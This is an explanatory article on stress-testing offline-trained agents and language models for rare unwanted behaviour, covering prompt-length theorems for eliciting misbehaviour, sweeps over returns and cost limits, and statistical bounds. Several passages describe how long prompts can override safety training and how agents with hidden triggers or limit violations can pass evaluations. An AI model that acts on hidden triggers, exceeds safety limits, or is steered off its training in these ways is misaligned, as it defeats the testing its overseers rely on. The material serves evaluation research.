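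The agent's actions carry this evidence if the environment responds in the same way whoever is acting, because the probabilities of the resulting states are then the same for forbidden and ordinary recordings and cancel out of the odds. Reversing out of the depot is 99 times more likely in forbidden recordings than in ordinary ones, so it raises the odds of a forbidden recording from 1:99 to 1:1. More steps in the same operator's style will not raise the odds further if the operator drove identically up to the junction on ordinary days. An agent with a short context window, such as the Decision Transformer, also loses evidence from steps that have dropped out of the window.

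Language models offer a check on whether trained networks add up evidence like this. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 example answers in the style of an unusual persona, such as a psychopathic one. They then measured the probability that the next answer would match the persona. It rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, as the odds calculation predicts. But later examples counted for less than earlier ones. The log of the odds after N examples followed

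log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b reflects how plausible the persona was at the start, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the discount for repetition. For Llama-3.1-8B, predictions from their full model, which also includes direct changes to the network's internal activity, correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities on held-out data.

With the discount, and an α of 0.5 chosen only for illustration, the five steps in the example count as √5, or about 2.2. The probability of X after five steps is then about 11% instead of 71%, and X becomes more likely than not only after 18 steps. A tester who relies on the simple calculation may therefore try only openings that are too short. Bigelow and colleagues warn that behaviour can change suddenly once the context passes some length, and their fitted curve predicted where the change would come.

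A good fit to this curve does not prove that a network weighs hypotheses. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar curve and considers the competing explanation, that the model copies patterns from recent tokens. Another problem is that nobody knows the starting odds of a pretrained language model. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) says this is why it could not check one of its predictions directly on such models. Testers of an offline-trained agent are better placed, because anyone with the recordings can count how many contain X.

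### The matching theorem for language models

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component and P₊ a well-behaved one. The symbol α here has nothing to do with the discount above; it is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions:

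- α is above zero.
- P₋ scores at most γ on average after every possible prompt, where γ is negative.
- However long the text so far, the next sentence that P₋ produces favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average. The measure is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities.

Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero there is a prompt after which the whole model scores below γ + ε on average. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

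(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof builds the prompt out of sentences from P₋. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by roughly e^β, just as each step multiplied the odds by three in the robot example. The required prompt therefore lengthens only slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. With β = log 3, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives eight sentences. If the ill-behaved component is ten thousand times rarer, with an α of one in a million, it gives 16.

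Wolf and colleagues also extend the theorem to common safeguards. A fixed, well-behaved opening prompt increases the sufficient length by an amount proportional to the opening prompt's length. Generating n answers and keeping the best adds log n / β sentences to the sufficient length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies become evidence for P₊, so the user has to supply more text to outweigh them.

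They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a model trained to be helpful and harmless. Nobody can extract the true P₋ from such a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as prompts. For the behaviour "agreeableness", they estimated (log 1/α)/β at about three sentences, and the original model turned disagreeable after about that many. A well-behaved opening prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Their estimates of log 1/α ranged from 18 to 30, which puts the bad component's initial weight below one in ten million. These figures are rough because they depend on the fine-tuned copy resembling the real component.

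Critics have replied that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Consider a model that ignores its prompt and makes each sentence bad with probability α. Its bad sentences are easy to tell from good ones, but no prompt makes them more common. The theorem does not apply because each sentence is drawn independently, so the model has no component that is bad all the time. For a similar reason, the theorem does not apply to a model that can change character halfway through a text. The theorem is correct as stated, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given network behaves like a fixed mixture. Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how far real models decompose like this to future work.

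The Llama experiment is some evidence that this model does, at least for short prompts. The third assumption is also stronger than the proof needs. Wolf and colleagues show that the proof still works if β shrinks as the prompt grows, although the required length then depends on α differently. A shrinking β would fit the diminishing returns that Bigelow and colleagues measured.

The mixture is more concrete for an offline-trained agent, because different people or policies did produce the recordings. But few of them did X in every episode, and the theorem guarantees only that the model can become as bad as its bad component. For the delivery operator, that means taking the forbidden route in half the runs. Even so, if the agent infers who is acting and C contains long openings, training that makes X rare without removing it will not keep p(c) low throughout C. A tester who has the recordings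 can also apply the idea behind the proof by taking openings directly from the trajectories that contain X.

### Return coverage

The reweighting formula divides by P(g | s), so it gives a value only for returns that occur in the recordings. *Return coverage* is the requirement that the chosen target be common enough there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues state it as P(g | s₁) ≥ α_f for every starting state s₁, where g is the target and α_f is a positive number. They also require that the user lower the return-to-go by each reward received, and that each step turn out differently from its usual result with a probability of at most ε. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, then on average

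target − return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α_f + 2) × H²

With ε = 0, the right-hand side is zero and the agent does not fall short of its target. With even a little randomness, coverage matters a great deal. With ten steps and ε = 0.001, the gap is at most 0.4 for a target that occurs in half the recordings. For a target that occurs in 1% of them, the bound is 10.2, which is no restriction because the highest possible return is 10.

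Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the agent does miss its target. Nearly all the recorded episodes use an action that rarely returns 1, and the few others use an action that nearly always does. Suppose the first action appears in 90% of episodes and returns 1 in 10% of those, while the second appears in 10% and returns 1 in 90% of those. Each action then accounts for half of the episodes that returned 1, so an agent asked for 1 picks each action half the time and gets 1 in only half its runs. In a longer episode, the return it failed to earn would stay in its target for the remaining steps, so a target that the data cover well at the start of an episode can become poorly covered later.

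Imperfect training also causes larger errors for rare targets. In a second theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the bound on the loss from training error contains the factor 1/α_f. If all episodes are equally long, those with return 40 supply only 1% of the delivery robot's training steps, so the network can get them badly wrong with little effect on its average penalty. The formula is therefore least reliable for rare targets, where the tester needs it most because a rare behaviour can dominate there.

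Coverage can be extremely low even when the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a four-state environment where only a target return above half the episode length, H, makes the ideal agent more likely to choose the better first action. The recorded policy achieves any given return of that size with a probability of at most 10^(−H/2), which for 20 steps is at most one episode in ten billion. The rare choice in this example is the good one, but the arithmetic would be the same for an unwanted behaviour that only an extreme target brings out. A developer could collect a very large dataset that contains no episode with that return.

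Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, explain which targets remain. If the dataset contains three trajectories with returns of 75, 80 and 81, the formula covers only those three numbers. Liu and colleagues then drop the rule that the return-to-go must fall by exactly the reward received. At each step, they enter the highest return-to-go that any trajectory in the data achieved from the current state. In their example, the agent can then combine actions from different trajectories and do better than all three. A tester who controls the program around the agent can reset the return-to-go in the same way. The formula still gives the probability of each action, because every pair of state and return-to-go occurs in the data, but the agent's complete route may match no trajectory there. To predict X, the tester then has to multiply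 probabilities step by step, because counting complete trajectories misses routes that the agent pieces together.

For the delivery robot, targets of 75 and 200 have no coverage. The formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined and does not mean that X has probability zero. The network will still output an action. At 75, it might blend what it learned at 60 and 90, or follow one of them. At 200, it might act as it does at 90, or do something that appears nowhere in the recordings. The outcome depends on the network's structure and training. The targets that Chen and colleagues used on Qbert and Seaquest, far above any recorded return, also have no coverage. A tester cannot determine by counting recordings whether X appears at targets without coverage, however complete the recordings are.

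## Running a sweep of returns, costs and prompts on a real agent

Counting recordings is not enough to predict what a trained network will do, so the tester also has to run the agent. A useful sweep brings out many different behaviours, and the tester can check this in its records.

### Setting up the sweep

The following procedure suits an agent that accepts a target return, a prompt and a cost limit:

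1. Spread targets evenly from the lowest recorded return to the highest. Add any return that the counts single out, such as 40 for the delivery robot, and several targets beyond both ends.
2. Collect prompts or openings of several lengths. Take some from ordinary trajectories, some from each known source of recordings and some from trajectories that contain X. Include runs in which the agent chooses its own opening.
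3. Choose cost limits across and beyond the range of recorded costs.
4. Run combinations of these settings from many starting states.
5. For every run, log the requested condition, the starting state, the return and cost achieved, and the full trajectory with the return-to-go at each step. Then apply the detector for X.

Starting states matter because many of these agents are deterministic. If the simulator is deterministic too, thirty repeats from one starting state will be identical.

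*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) tested seven evenly spaced target returns on three trained copies of each agent, with 100 episodes per target on MuJoCo bodies and 10 on Atari games. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) placed its targets 100 points apart and ran each one 30 times. If returns go from 0 to 5,000, such a grid has 51 targets and takes 1,530 runs. Combining it with ten openings and three cost limits takes 45,900 runs, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on most physical robots. A tester who cannot run the full grid can draw combinations from it at random.

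Both groups wanted to measure how closely the return follows the target, so some of their choices do not suit a search for rare behaviour. Tanaka and colleagues chose targets between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns. Only 1% of the delivery robot's recordings have a return of 40, so under this rule its targets would start at 60. The sweep would leave out 40, the only target at which the robot usually takes the forbidden route.

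The tester needs the achieved return to see whether the agent responds to its target, but the return does not show what the agent did. Ten of the delivery robot's hundred recordings with a return of 40 used the ordinary route. HalfCheetah rewards forward speed and penalises effort, so a low return could mean slow running or wasted effort. Yang and Zhang therefore also recorded the speed of their agent, Q-Align DT. It ran faster at higher targets and adjusted its gait and speed during the episode.

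### Testing only at high targets

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang and Zhang say that setting a sufficiently large return-to-go is a standard way to evaluate these models. Their results show that such a test establishes little about other target returns. The table below averages their figures over nine D4RL datasets, with scores scaled so that 100 is an expert's score. The error is the root mean square difference between requested and achieved scores over the whole sweep, so lower is better.

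| Agent | Score at high targets | Error in following targets |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-Align DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS add a value function, which estimates the return that will follow an action, and train the network to choose actions with high estimates. They score well when the user wants a high return, but according to Yang and Zhang they aim for high returns whatever the target. Q-Align DT also uses a value function, but only to penalise the network when raising the target leads to an action with a lower estimate, or lowering it leads to one with a higher estimate. It scores close to QT and QCS on high targets and follows targets far better than either.

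Yang and Zhang also removed one small layer from Q-Align DT. On the medium datasets, the high-target score fell only from 87.7 to 87.2, but the error in following targets rose from 9.2 to 14.2. An evaluator who saw only the high-target scores could not have told the two versions apart.

The gap matters most for agents that follow instructions well. When QT runs at a high target, the tester probably sees much of the behaviour that changing the target can produce. The same test on Q-Align DT covers only one end of a wide range of behaviour, so as agents become easier to steer, the usual test provides less evidence that a behaviour is absent.

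### Agents that barely respond to the target

Tanaka and colleagues examined the internals of a Decision Transformer to find out why the returns it achieved did not follow its targets. A transformer passes information between tokens by *attention*, in which each token takes in a weighted average of its own contents and those of earlier tokens. The weights, called attention scores, add up to one, so more attention to states leaves less for returns-to-go.

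Tanaka and colleagues trained the agent on the medium-replay recordings of Ant, a simulated four-legged body. They then examined the first attention layer at the state token from which the network predicts its action. Most of the attention went to state tokens and very little to the returns-to-go. Consistent with this, the agent earned about the same return whatever target they requested. Over 100 episodes per target, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line from every starting value and ended far below zero.

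Attention scores alone are weak evidence of a cause. A token with a small weight can still have a large effect if its contents are large, and later layers may use it differently. Changing the network gives better evidence. Tanaka and colleagues built a version with two additions, also abbreviated RADT but unrelated to Li and Zitnik's agent. The first addition attends only to returns-to-go, so it cannot attend to states. The second rescales each state and action token by amounts computed from the return-to-go at the same step. Together, they reduced the average gap between requested and achieved return on the Ant data from 23.2 to 3.5, on a scale from 0 for the lowest target to 100 for the highest. The gap was 42% of the original agent's with only the first addition and 19% with only the second.

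Across all tasks, the new design reduced the gap by 44.6% on MuJoCo and 65.5% on Atari. The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4%, but these do not match its results tables. They are close to the percentages of the gap that remained.

For comparison, an agent that ignores its target and always scores 50 would have an average gap of 28.6 across seven targets from 0 to 100, and one that always scores 80 would have a gap of 36.7. The plain Decision Transformer's gap was 36.9 on the medium HalfCheetah data and 37.3 on the medium Ant data. The new design reduced the HalfCheetah gap only slightly, to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues blame the extremely uneven spread of returns in these two datasets. If nearly all the recordings earned about the same return, a network has few examples to learn what other targets mean.

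The evidence on HalfCheetah conflicts. Chen and colleagues reported that the Decision Transformer matched its targets almost perfectly on the medium-replay data. Tanaka and colleagues found a modest gap of 7.2 on the same dataset. Yang and Zhang found almost no response to the target on HalfCheetah. Their error on medium-replay was 30.9, while an agent that always scored 50 would have an error of about 28.9 on the same measure.

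Part of the difference probably comes from the range of targets. Tanaka and colleagues stayed within the recorded returns, while Yang and Zhang used all of D4RL's scale, including scores that a half-trained agent's recordings rarely or never reach. But the range cannot explain all of the difference, because Yang and Zhang also tested Tanaka and colleagues' design on this dataset and measured an error of 50.2, where Tanaka and colleagues had found a gap of 1.8. The tester therefore has to measure the response of the agent under test and cannot take it from a paper about the same type of agent.

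The slope of achieved return against requested return is a simple measure of how closely the agent follows its target. If the delivery robot earns 88 at a target of 40 and 90 at a target of 90, the slope is 2/50, or 0.04, where perfect matching would give 1. With a slope this low, running 50 targets 30 times each is close to repeating one test 1,500 times. The runs give information about the robot's usual behaviour but elicit little other behaviour.

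A flat line can be mildly reassuring. If the target had no effect at all, p(c) would be the same at every target, and all 1,500 runs would count as evidence about one probability. But a change in how often a rare behaviour occurs may barely affect the average return. If ordinary runs earn 90 and runs with X earn 40, a rise in p(c) from 0 to 2% lowers the average by only one point.

An unresponsive agent can also make X harder to find. The reweighting formula predicts that a responsive robot will take the forbidden route in 90% of runs at a target of 40. A robot that ignores its target but otherwise imitates the data would take that route in 1% of runs at every target. In thirty runs at a target of 40, the unresponsive robot would have only about a 26% chance of taking the forbidden route at least once, while the responsive robot would almost certainly do so.

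When changing the target return has little effect on behaviour, the tester should use more of the test runs to vary prompts and openings. Tanaka and colleagues found that attention went mostly to states, which suggests that the recent states in the context window influence the action more than the target does. Short prompts can have a large effect in agents trained to use them. On a task where HalfCheetah has to run at a given speed and the best possible return is close to zero, Yang and Zhang list an average return of −38.6 for Prompt-DT with five steps of expert demonstration, and −188.4 for a version without prompts.

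A Decision Transformer's window also contains earlier returns-to-go. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these are redundant. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is a reward the agent has already received, and under the standard assumptions past rewards add nothing to what the history of observations and actions reveals about the current state. The paper's simplified agent uses only the latest return-to-go and scores higher than the original. The original design still feeds the earlier values into the network, so a false reward history is a separate condition to test on a plain Decision Transformer with a 20-step window. The simplified agent has only one return-to-go to vary.

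### Targets outside the data

Chen and colleagues concluded from their results on Seaquest and some other Atari games that their agent can sometimes extrapolate beyond the best recorded return. A detector built from recorded examples of X might not recognise what the agent does when given a target above that return.

Later agents can perform well above the level of their training data, even at target returns meant to produce ordinary good performance. On the medium HalfCheetah data, Q-Align DT scores 65.3, compared with 43.1 for Chen and colleagues' clone of the recorded behaviour.

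Yang and Zhang also prove that as the target return grows without limit, Q-Align DT's action approaches the one that its value function rates highest. They infer that an abnormally large target will not make the agent erratic. The proof assumes that the dataset covers every possible action, which no finite log of continuous actions does, and it does not apply to a plain Decision Transformer. Even if the conclusion holds, the theorem predicts that the robot will take the forbidden shortcut if that shortcut has the highest estimated value.

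The Decision Transformer's architecture reduces the number of very large targets a tester needs to try. According to Chen and colleagues, the model multiplies the return-to-go by a list of learned weights and then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the resulting token to a standard size. Once the target is large enough to outweigh everything else in the token, doubling it hardly changes the rescaled token. One enormous positive target and one enormous negative target therefore approximately cover all the more extreme ones. The tester still needs a grid of targets between the highest recorded return and the point where increasing the target makes little difference, such as 10% above the highest recorded return, twice that return and five times that return.

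An agent can receive unusual inputs even when users make ordinary requests. In Tanaka and colleagues' experiment on Ant, even targets within the range of the data led to returns-to-go far below zero. If a delivery robot whose rewards are never negative earns 88 points at a target of 40, it finishes with a return-to-go of −48, which cannot occur in its training data. The procedure therefore logs the return-to-go at every step, so that a tester can see how much of each run took place outside the recorded range and look for X separately in that part.

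### Cost limits

Cost limits are the clearest safety example because developers knowingly train the agent on unsafe behaviour and rely on a number to stop it from behaving that way. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) train their agent on both low-cost and high-cost trajectories. They found that simply adding a cost token to a Decision Transformer "can hardly ensure safety in practice", and they also changed the training.

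They also propose a measure of how difficult a dataset is, which a tester can calculate before any runs. It is the best return among trajectories whose cost is at or below the limit, minus the best return among those at or above it. If the best safe trajectory earned 70 and the best unsafe one earned 100, the measure is −30, and an agent that pursues reward has a reason to exceed the limit. They conjecture that a good safe policy gets harder to find as this number falls, and their experiments support this. The measure can only compare datasets and limits for the same task. It can also mislead when outcomes depend heavily on luck, because a few lucky trajectories may combine high returns with low costs.

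Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* why a request for a low cost may fail. They extend the return-coverage bound to pairs of return and cost, so α_F becomes the proportion of recorded trajectories that had both the requested return and the requested cost. Out of 1,000 trajectories, 400 might earn 90 points and 300 might have zero cost, but only one might do both. If a user requests 90 points at zero cost, α_F is then 0.001 and the factor 1/α_F in the bound is 1,000, compared with 2.5 for the return alone. With a factor this large, the bound guarantees nothing useful if the environment has even a little randomness.

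As stated, the cost part of the theorem limits how far the actual average cost can fall below the requested one, but a safety claim needs a limit on how far it can rise above. The same argument seems to give that limit too, because the cost of each step is bounded, and Bai and colleagues treat the result as a bound on the mismatch in general. But the theorem concerns an ideal agent with unlimited data.

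Bai and colleagues also tested trained agents on 34 simulated tasks, including driving and robot locomotion, at three cost limits per task. The Constrained Decision Transformer's average cost exceeded the limit in 11 tasks. Their agent, which adds a penalty for cost and gives more weight to safe, high-return recordings, exceeded it in 5.

These counts probably understate the problem. For each task, the benchmark divides the agent's cost by the limit and averages the result over three limits. If the limits are 20, 40 and 80, and an agent has a cost of 30 whatever the limit, the ratios are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Their average is 0.875, so the benchmark rates the agent as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. The cost at each limit is also an average over episodes, so an agent with an average cost of 19 under a limit of 20 may exceed the limit in many episodes. A tester whose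 X is "exceeds the limit" has to count the episodes that exceed it, separately for each limit.

Agents have more trouble with several limits at once. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots two or three limits: one on collisions or leaving an area, one on going too fast and, in most tasks, one on going too slowly. A Constrained Decision Transformer adapted to several limits broke at least one of them on average in 9 of 10 tasks. Ni and colleagues also tested combinations of limits increasingly far from those in the training data, and the standard agent severely violated limits on unseen combinations. Their own agent, CORMA, stayed within every limit on the task they report in detail.

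Ni and colleagues designed CORMA to choose its own target return from the limits, because an unrealistically high target can lead an agent to put reward before safety. A sweep that fixes the target return at a modest value could therefore pass an agent that exceeds its cost limits when a user asks for a higher return. The tester has to vary return and cost together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With three limits and ten values for each, varying one limit at a time takes 30 settings, but testing every combination takes 1,000, before any variation in the target return.

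### Checking what the sweep can recover

A tester can estimate how sensitive a sweep is by checking whether it finds behaviours that are known to be in the data. The check has four steps:

1. Someone who did not design the sweep lists distinct behaviours in the recordings and writes a detector for each.
2. The tester runs the sweep without using the list.
3. They count how many of the listed behaviours appeared.
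4. For each one that did not appear, they run the agent at the returns, costs and openings of the recordings that contain it.

Suppose the list has 20 behaviours and the sweep recovers 14. Step 4 then elicits four of the other six. The agent had therefore learned at least 18 of the behaviours, and the sweep missed four of those, or 22%. The network may never have learned the remaining two, or they may need some other condition. Without step 4, the tester could not tell whether the sweep was weak or the network had learned less than its data contained.

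The sweep's designer should not see the list, because prompts using openings taken from the listed behaviours would make those behaviours easy to recover. The tester has no such openings for a behaviour that nobody has noticed. The listed behaviours should also be about as rare as the ones the tester is worried about, since a sweep that finds gaits from a tenth of the recordings may still miss one that appears in a thousandth of them.

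Some datasets come with a list of behaviours to test for. Macé and colleagues trained on policies with known descriptors, such as gaits and destinations, so a tester can check how many of these the agent reproduces. A medium-expert dataset contains only two known policies. If an agent shows expert behaviour at every target, it has recovered only one of them, and testing only high targets would not reveal that it failed to recover the other.

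Recovering all 20 listed behaviours does not show that the sweep would find unknown ones. It would be statistical evidence about the rest if the list were a random sample of everything the agent had learned, but people list what they can recognise and describe, which favours behaviours that are common, obvious or already known to be a problem. An unnoticed behaviour may be rarer, or may follow only from a particular opening. The list also leaves out routes that the agent pieces together from several recordings and anything it does only at target returns outside the data. Agent B, which copies a well-behaved agent under every tested condition and does X elsewhere, would pass the recovery check with the same score as the agent it copies.

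## Calculating what a clean sweep supports

A sweep is *clean* if the detector finds no X in any run. A clean sweep puts an upper bound on how often X occurs, but only for conditions drawn the same way as the tested ones. To extend the bound to every condition in C, the tester needs either a finite list of conditions or an assumption about how p(c) behaves between tested conditions.

### From clean runs to a bound

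Suppose each run shows X with probability p, independently of the other runs. All n runs are then clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 299, this is just under 5%. A tester with 299 clean runs can therefore rule out rates of 1% or more at 95% confidence. In general, the bound is

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. By this *rule of three*, a threshold of 0.001 requires about 3,000 clean runs, and a threshold of one in a million requires about three million.

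The 95% describes the method, which produces a clean sweep at most 5% of the time if the true rate is at or above the bound. It is not the probability that this particular agent meets the threshold, because that probability also depends on how plausible X was before the test.

The runs have to be independent, so identical repeats of a deterministic episode count as one run. The tester also has to divide the bound by the detector's sensitivity.

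Suppose the delivery robot behaves exactly as its recordings predict, and the tester runs it 300 times at a target of 90. The robot takes the forbidden route in 0.2% of runs at that target, so the probability that all 300 are clean is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. If they are, the tester can report a rate below 1%, which is correct for that target. At a target of 60, the robot never takes the forbidden route, so any number of runs would be clean. At a target of 40, it takes that route in 90% of runs.

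If the tester instead draws each target at random from the returns in the data, the forbidden route appears in 1% of runs on average, which is its share of the recordings. The tester then needs about 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. This holds only for an ideal agent, and a real one may have learned little about a return as rare as 40. If the tester tries the three returns equally often, the average rate rises to about 30%, and nine runs are enough.

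The tester can convert a bound for one way of choosing conditions into a bound for another by comparing how often each condition comes up. If users choose no condition more than k times as often as the tester did, their average rate of X is at most k times the tester's. Suppose 299 clean runs, with targets drawn from the recorded returns, have put the tester's average rate of X below 1%. A user who always asks for 90 chooses it twice as often as the tester did, so that user's rate is below 2%. A user who always asks for 40 chooses it 100 times as often, so the bound rises to 100% and rules nothing out. If the tester had tried the three targets equally often, k would be 3 for any user who asks only for those targets.

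A tester with a fixed number of runs can try many conditions once or a few conditions many times. Using a new condition for every run better supports a claim about the average rate across conditions, but the tester can then easily miss a low rate under any one condition. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained language models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around the training. When each model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 17.9% with Olmo-3-7B.

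The second test differs from the first in both token sampling and the number of answers, so the repeats do not explain the whole difference. The figures also depend on the automated judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge makes fewer such errors, but a tester who repeats runs thousands of times still needs a detector with almost no false alarms, or a person to review the flagged runs.

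### When users meet the trigger more often than the tester

Srivastava calculates how badly a tester can misjudge an agent that does X only on certain trigger inputs. Let ε be the share of test runs that hit a trigger and δ the share of users' runs that do. L is the difference in average harm between runs that hit a trigger and runs that do not, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester draws m runs from a fixed distribution and estimates the average harm to users. For any method of estimation, there is an agent for which the expected error is at least

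(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, one test run in 10,000 hits a trigger, but half of the users' runs do.

| Test runs | Chance of hitting a trigger | Expected error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.05 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.006 |

The first row follows from comparing a safe agent, whose average harm to users is 0, with an unsafe one, whose average harm is 0.5. The probability that none of the 1,000 runs hits a trigger is about 0.905. In that case the two agents produce the same record, so the tester gives both the same estimate, and the two errors add up to at least 0.5. Averaged over the two agents, the expected error is therefore at least 0.25 × 0.905, or about 0.23. Srivastava's proof is less direct and loses a factor of two, which gives the 0.11 in the table.

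The result for testers who choose each run in the light of earlier ones is much weaker. The guaranteed error is

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same ε, L and number of runs, this is about 0.00002. The formula does not contain δ, because users hit the randomly scattered triggers in this proof no more often on average than the tester does. A large gap between δ and ε requires information that the tester lacks, such as the secret key in Srivastava's cryptographic construction. That construction fails if the tester can compute the function linking the two halves of a trigger, because the tester can then generate triggers too.

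An offline-trained agent can create such a gap without any secret key. The operator who always reverses out of the depot gives the agent that opening on every trip, while a tester who doesn't know about the habit may never try it. The tester can learn about the habit from the recordings, which is a reason to insist on seeing them.

Srivastava also calculates how many runs it takes to find a trigger. If each run independently hits one with probability ε, the first hit comes after 1/ε runs on average, and

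ln(1/η)/ε

runs find one with a probability of at least 1 − η. For ε = 0.001, the average is 1,000 runs, with 2,996 for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. This is the rule of three read in the other direction. Srivastava presents the formula as the number of runs that detection requires, but the proof shows only that this number is enough. The exact minimum for 95% is 2,995, so the distinction matters only when triggers are common.

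The paper is a single-author preprint from February 2026. Its proof of a separate theorem, on reading a model's internal activity, still contains an abandoned calculation, but the results used here are short enough to check by hand. These results concern the worst case, and Srivastava states that they do not show that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

### Reusing the test conditions

The rule of three also assumes that nobody used the test conditions to build or adjust the agent. Suppose a developer sees X under some tested conditions, retrains the agent until X no longer appears under them, and runs the same sweep again. The second sweep is clean, but the agent may still show X under untested conditions.

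In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) works out what an evaluator can learn when the developer may have seen every test case. The evaluator sees the model's outputs on n cases drawn from a distribution and has to estimate the model's average score over the whole distribution. Talwar proves that this is possible only if a small number of cases makes up nearly all of the distribution. If the score is 1 when X occurs and 0 otherwise, an evaluator can achieve an average error of 1% from 1,000 cases only if some set of 1,000 cases accounts for at least 98% of the probability.

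The proof adds a probability distribution over cases to the argument about agents A and B. Two models that agree on all n known cases can have true averages that differ by as much as the total probability of the unseen cases.

Some practical distributions pass this test. Talwar cites a collection of Reddit posts in which 1,000 words make up nearly three quarters of all word occurrences, 10,000 make up nearly 93% and 100,000 nearly 99%, so a moderate word list could be enough to evaluate a text-to-speech system. The delivery robot's recorded returns also pass, since there are only three. Prompts that contain precise measurements of position and speed fail because they almost never repeat, so no short list makes up most of them.

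Even for a distribution that passes, evaluation on known cases takes more draws. If there are k possible cases and none of n known draws shows a failure, the remaining uncertainty shrinks roughly as k/n, with an additional logarithmic factor, instead of as 1/n. The evaluator has to see almost all the cases that matter, because good behaviour in one case doesn't assure good behaviour in the next.

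With fresh cases, these difficulties disappear, and ordinary sampling works for any model and any fixed distribution. Talwar devotes much of the paper to tasks where fresh questions are easy to get but correct answers are hard to get. A tester looking for X does not have this problem if the detector can judge the agent's trajectory on its own, because the tester can draw a new condition, run the agent and apply the detector. Openings copied from the training recordings are still the best place to look for X, but a tester who wants a bound on prompts that users will write has to draw new prompts. That bound still assumes that users' conditions follow the same distribution, and Talwar does not analyse changes in the distribution.

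### Searching all the conditions

In the cases so far, a clean sweep supports claims about an average. In two situations, it also supports the claim that p(c) is below the threshold for every c in C.

The simpler one is a finite list. Suppose the robot accepts only five targets, and the tester runs each of them 300 times from randomly drawn starting states. If X occurred in 1% or more of the runs at any one target, that target's 300 runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time. So 1,500 clean runs support the every-condition claim with t = 0.01, at 95% confidence. The tester doesn't need to correct for testing five targets, because a single bad target makes a clean sweep unlikely. The tester does need a correction to get valid bounds for the remaining targets after X has appeared at one of them.

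The starting states are only a sample. If one starting state in 10,000 always leads to X, the sweep will probably miss it, which is consistent with the 1% bound. Certainty is possible only if the starting states also form a finite list and both the agent and the environment are deterministic. In that case, with five targets and 200 starting states, 1,000 runs cover everything that can happen.

When the target can be any number, the tester needs a limit on how fast p(c) changes, which mathematicians call a *Lipschitz constant*. Take targets from 0 to 100 and suppose that p(c) changes by at most 0.01 per unit. The tester proceeds as follows:

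1. Test the targets 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100, which makes 51 points.
2. Run the agent 700 times at each point. If all the runs are clean, the rate at every point is below 1%. This allows for the 51 simultaneous statements by giving each of them only a 51st of the permitted 5% error.
3. Add the largest possible change between a target and its nearest tested point. No target is more than one unit away, so this is 0.01.

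The rate is then below about 2% everywhere on the scale, after 35,700 runs. A tester who decides in advance to claim a bound only if the whole sweep is clean can instead use the argument for the finite list, which gives the same bound with 300 runs per point, or 15,300 in total.

The result depends heavily on the assumed limit on how fast the rate can change. In the delivery robot example, the rate of the forbidden route falls from 90% at a target of 40 to zero at 60. That is an average change of 0.045 per unit, so the limit of 0.01 is false for an agent that has learned its data exactly. With a limit of 0.045, the tester would need 226 points to keep the addition in step 3 at 1%. Even that limit would be too low if the robot switched routes more suddenly somewhere between 40 and 60.

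Some agents have no such limit. If the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, and the environment and starting state are fixed, p(c) is either 0 or 1 at every target, so any change is a jump between the two. A gradual change in p(c) requires some randomness, such as varied starting states or sampled actions.

### More than one dimension

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 100 with the same spacing of 2, the grid has 51¹⁰ points, or about 10¹⁷. Testing each point once would take almost 4,000 years at a million runs per second.

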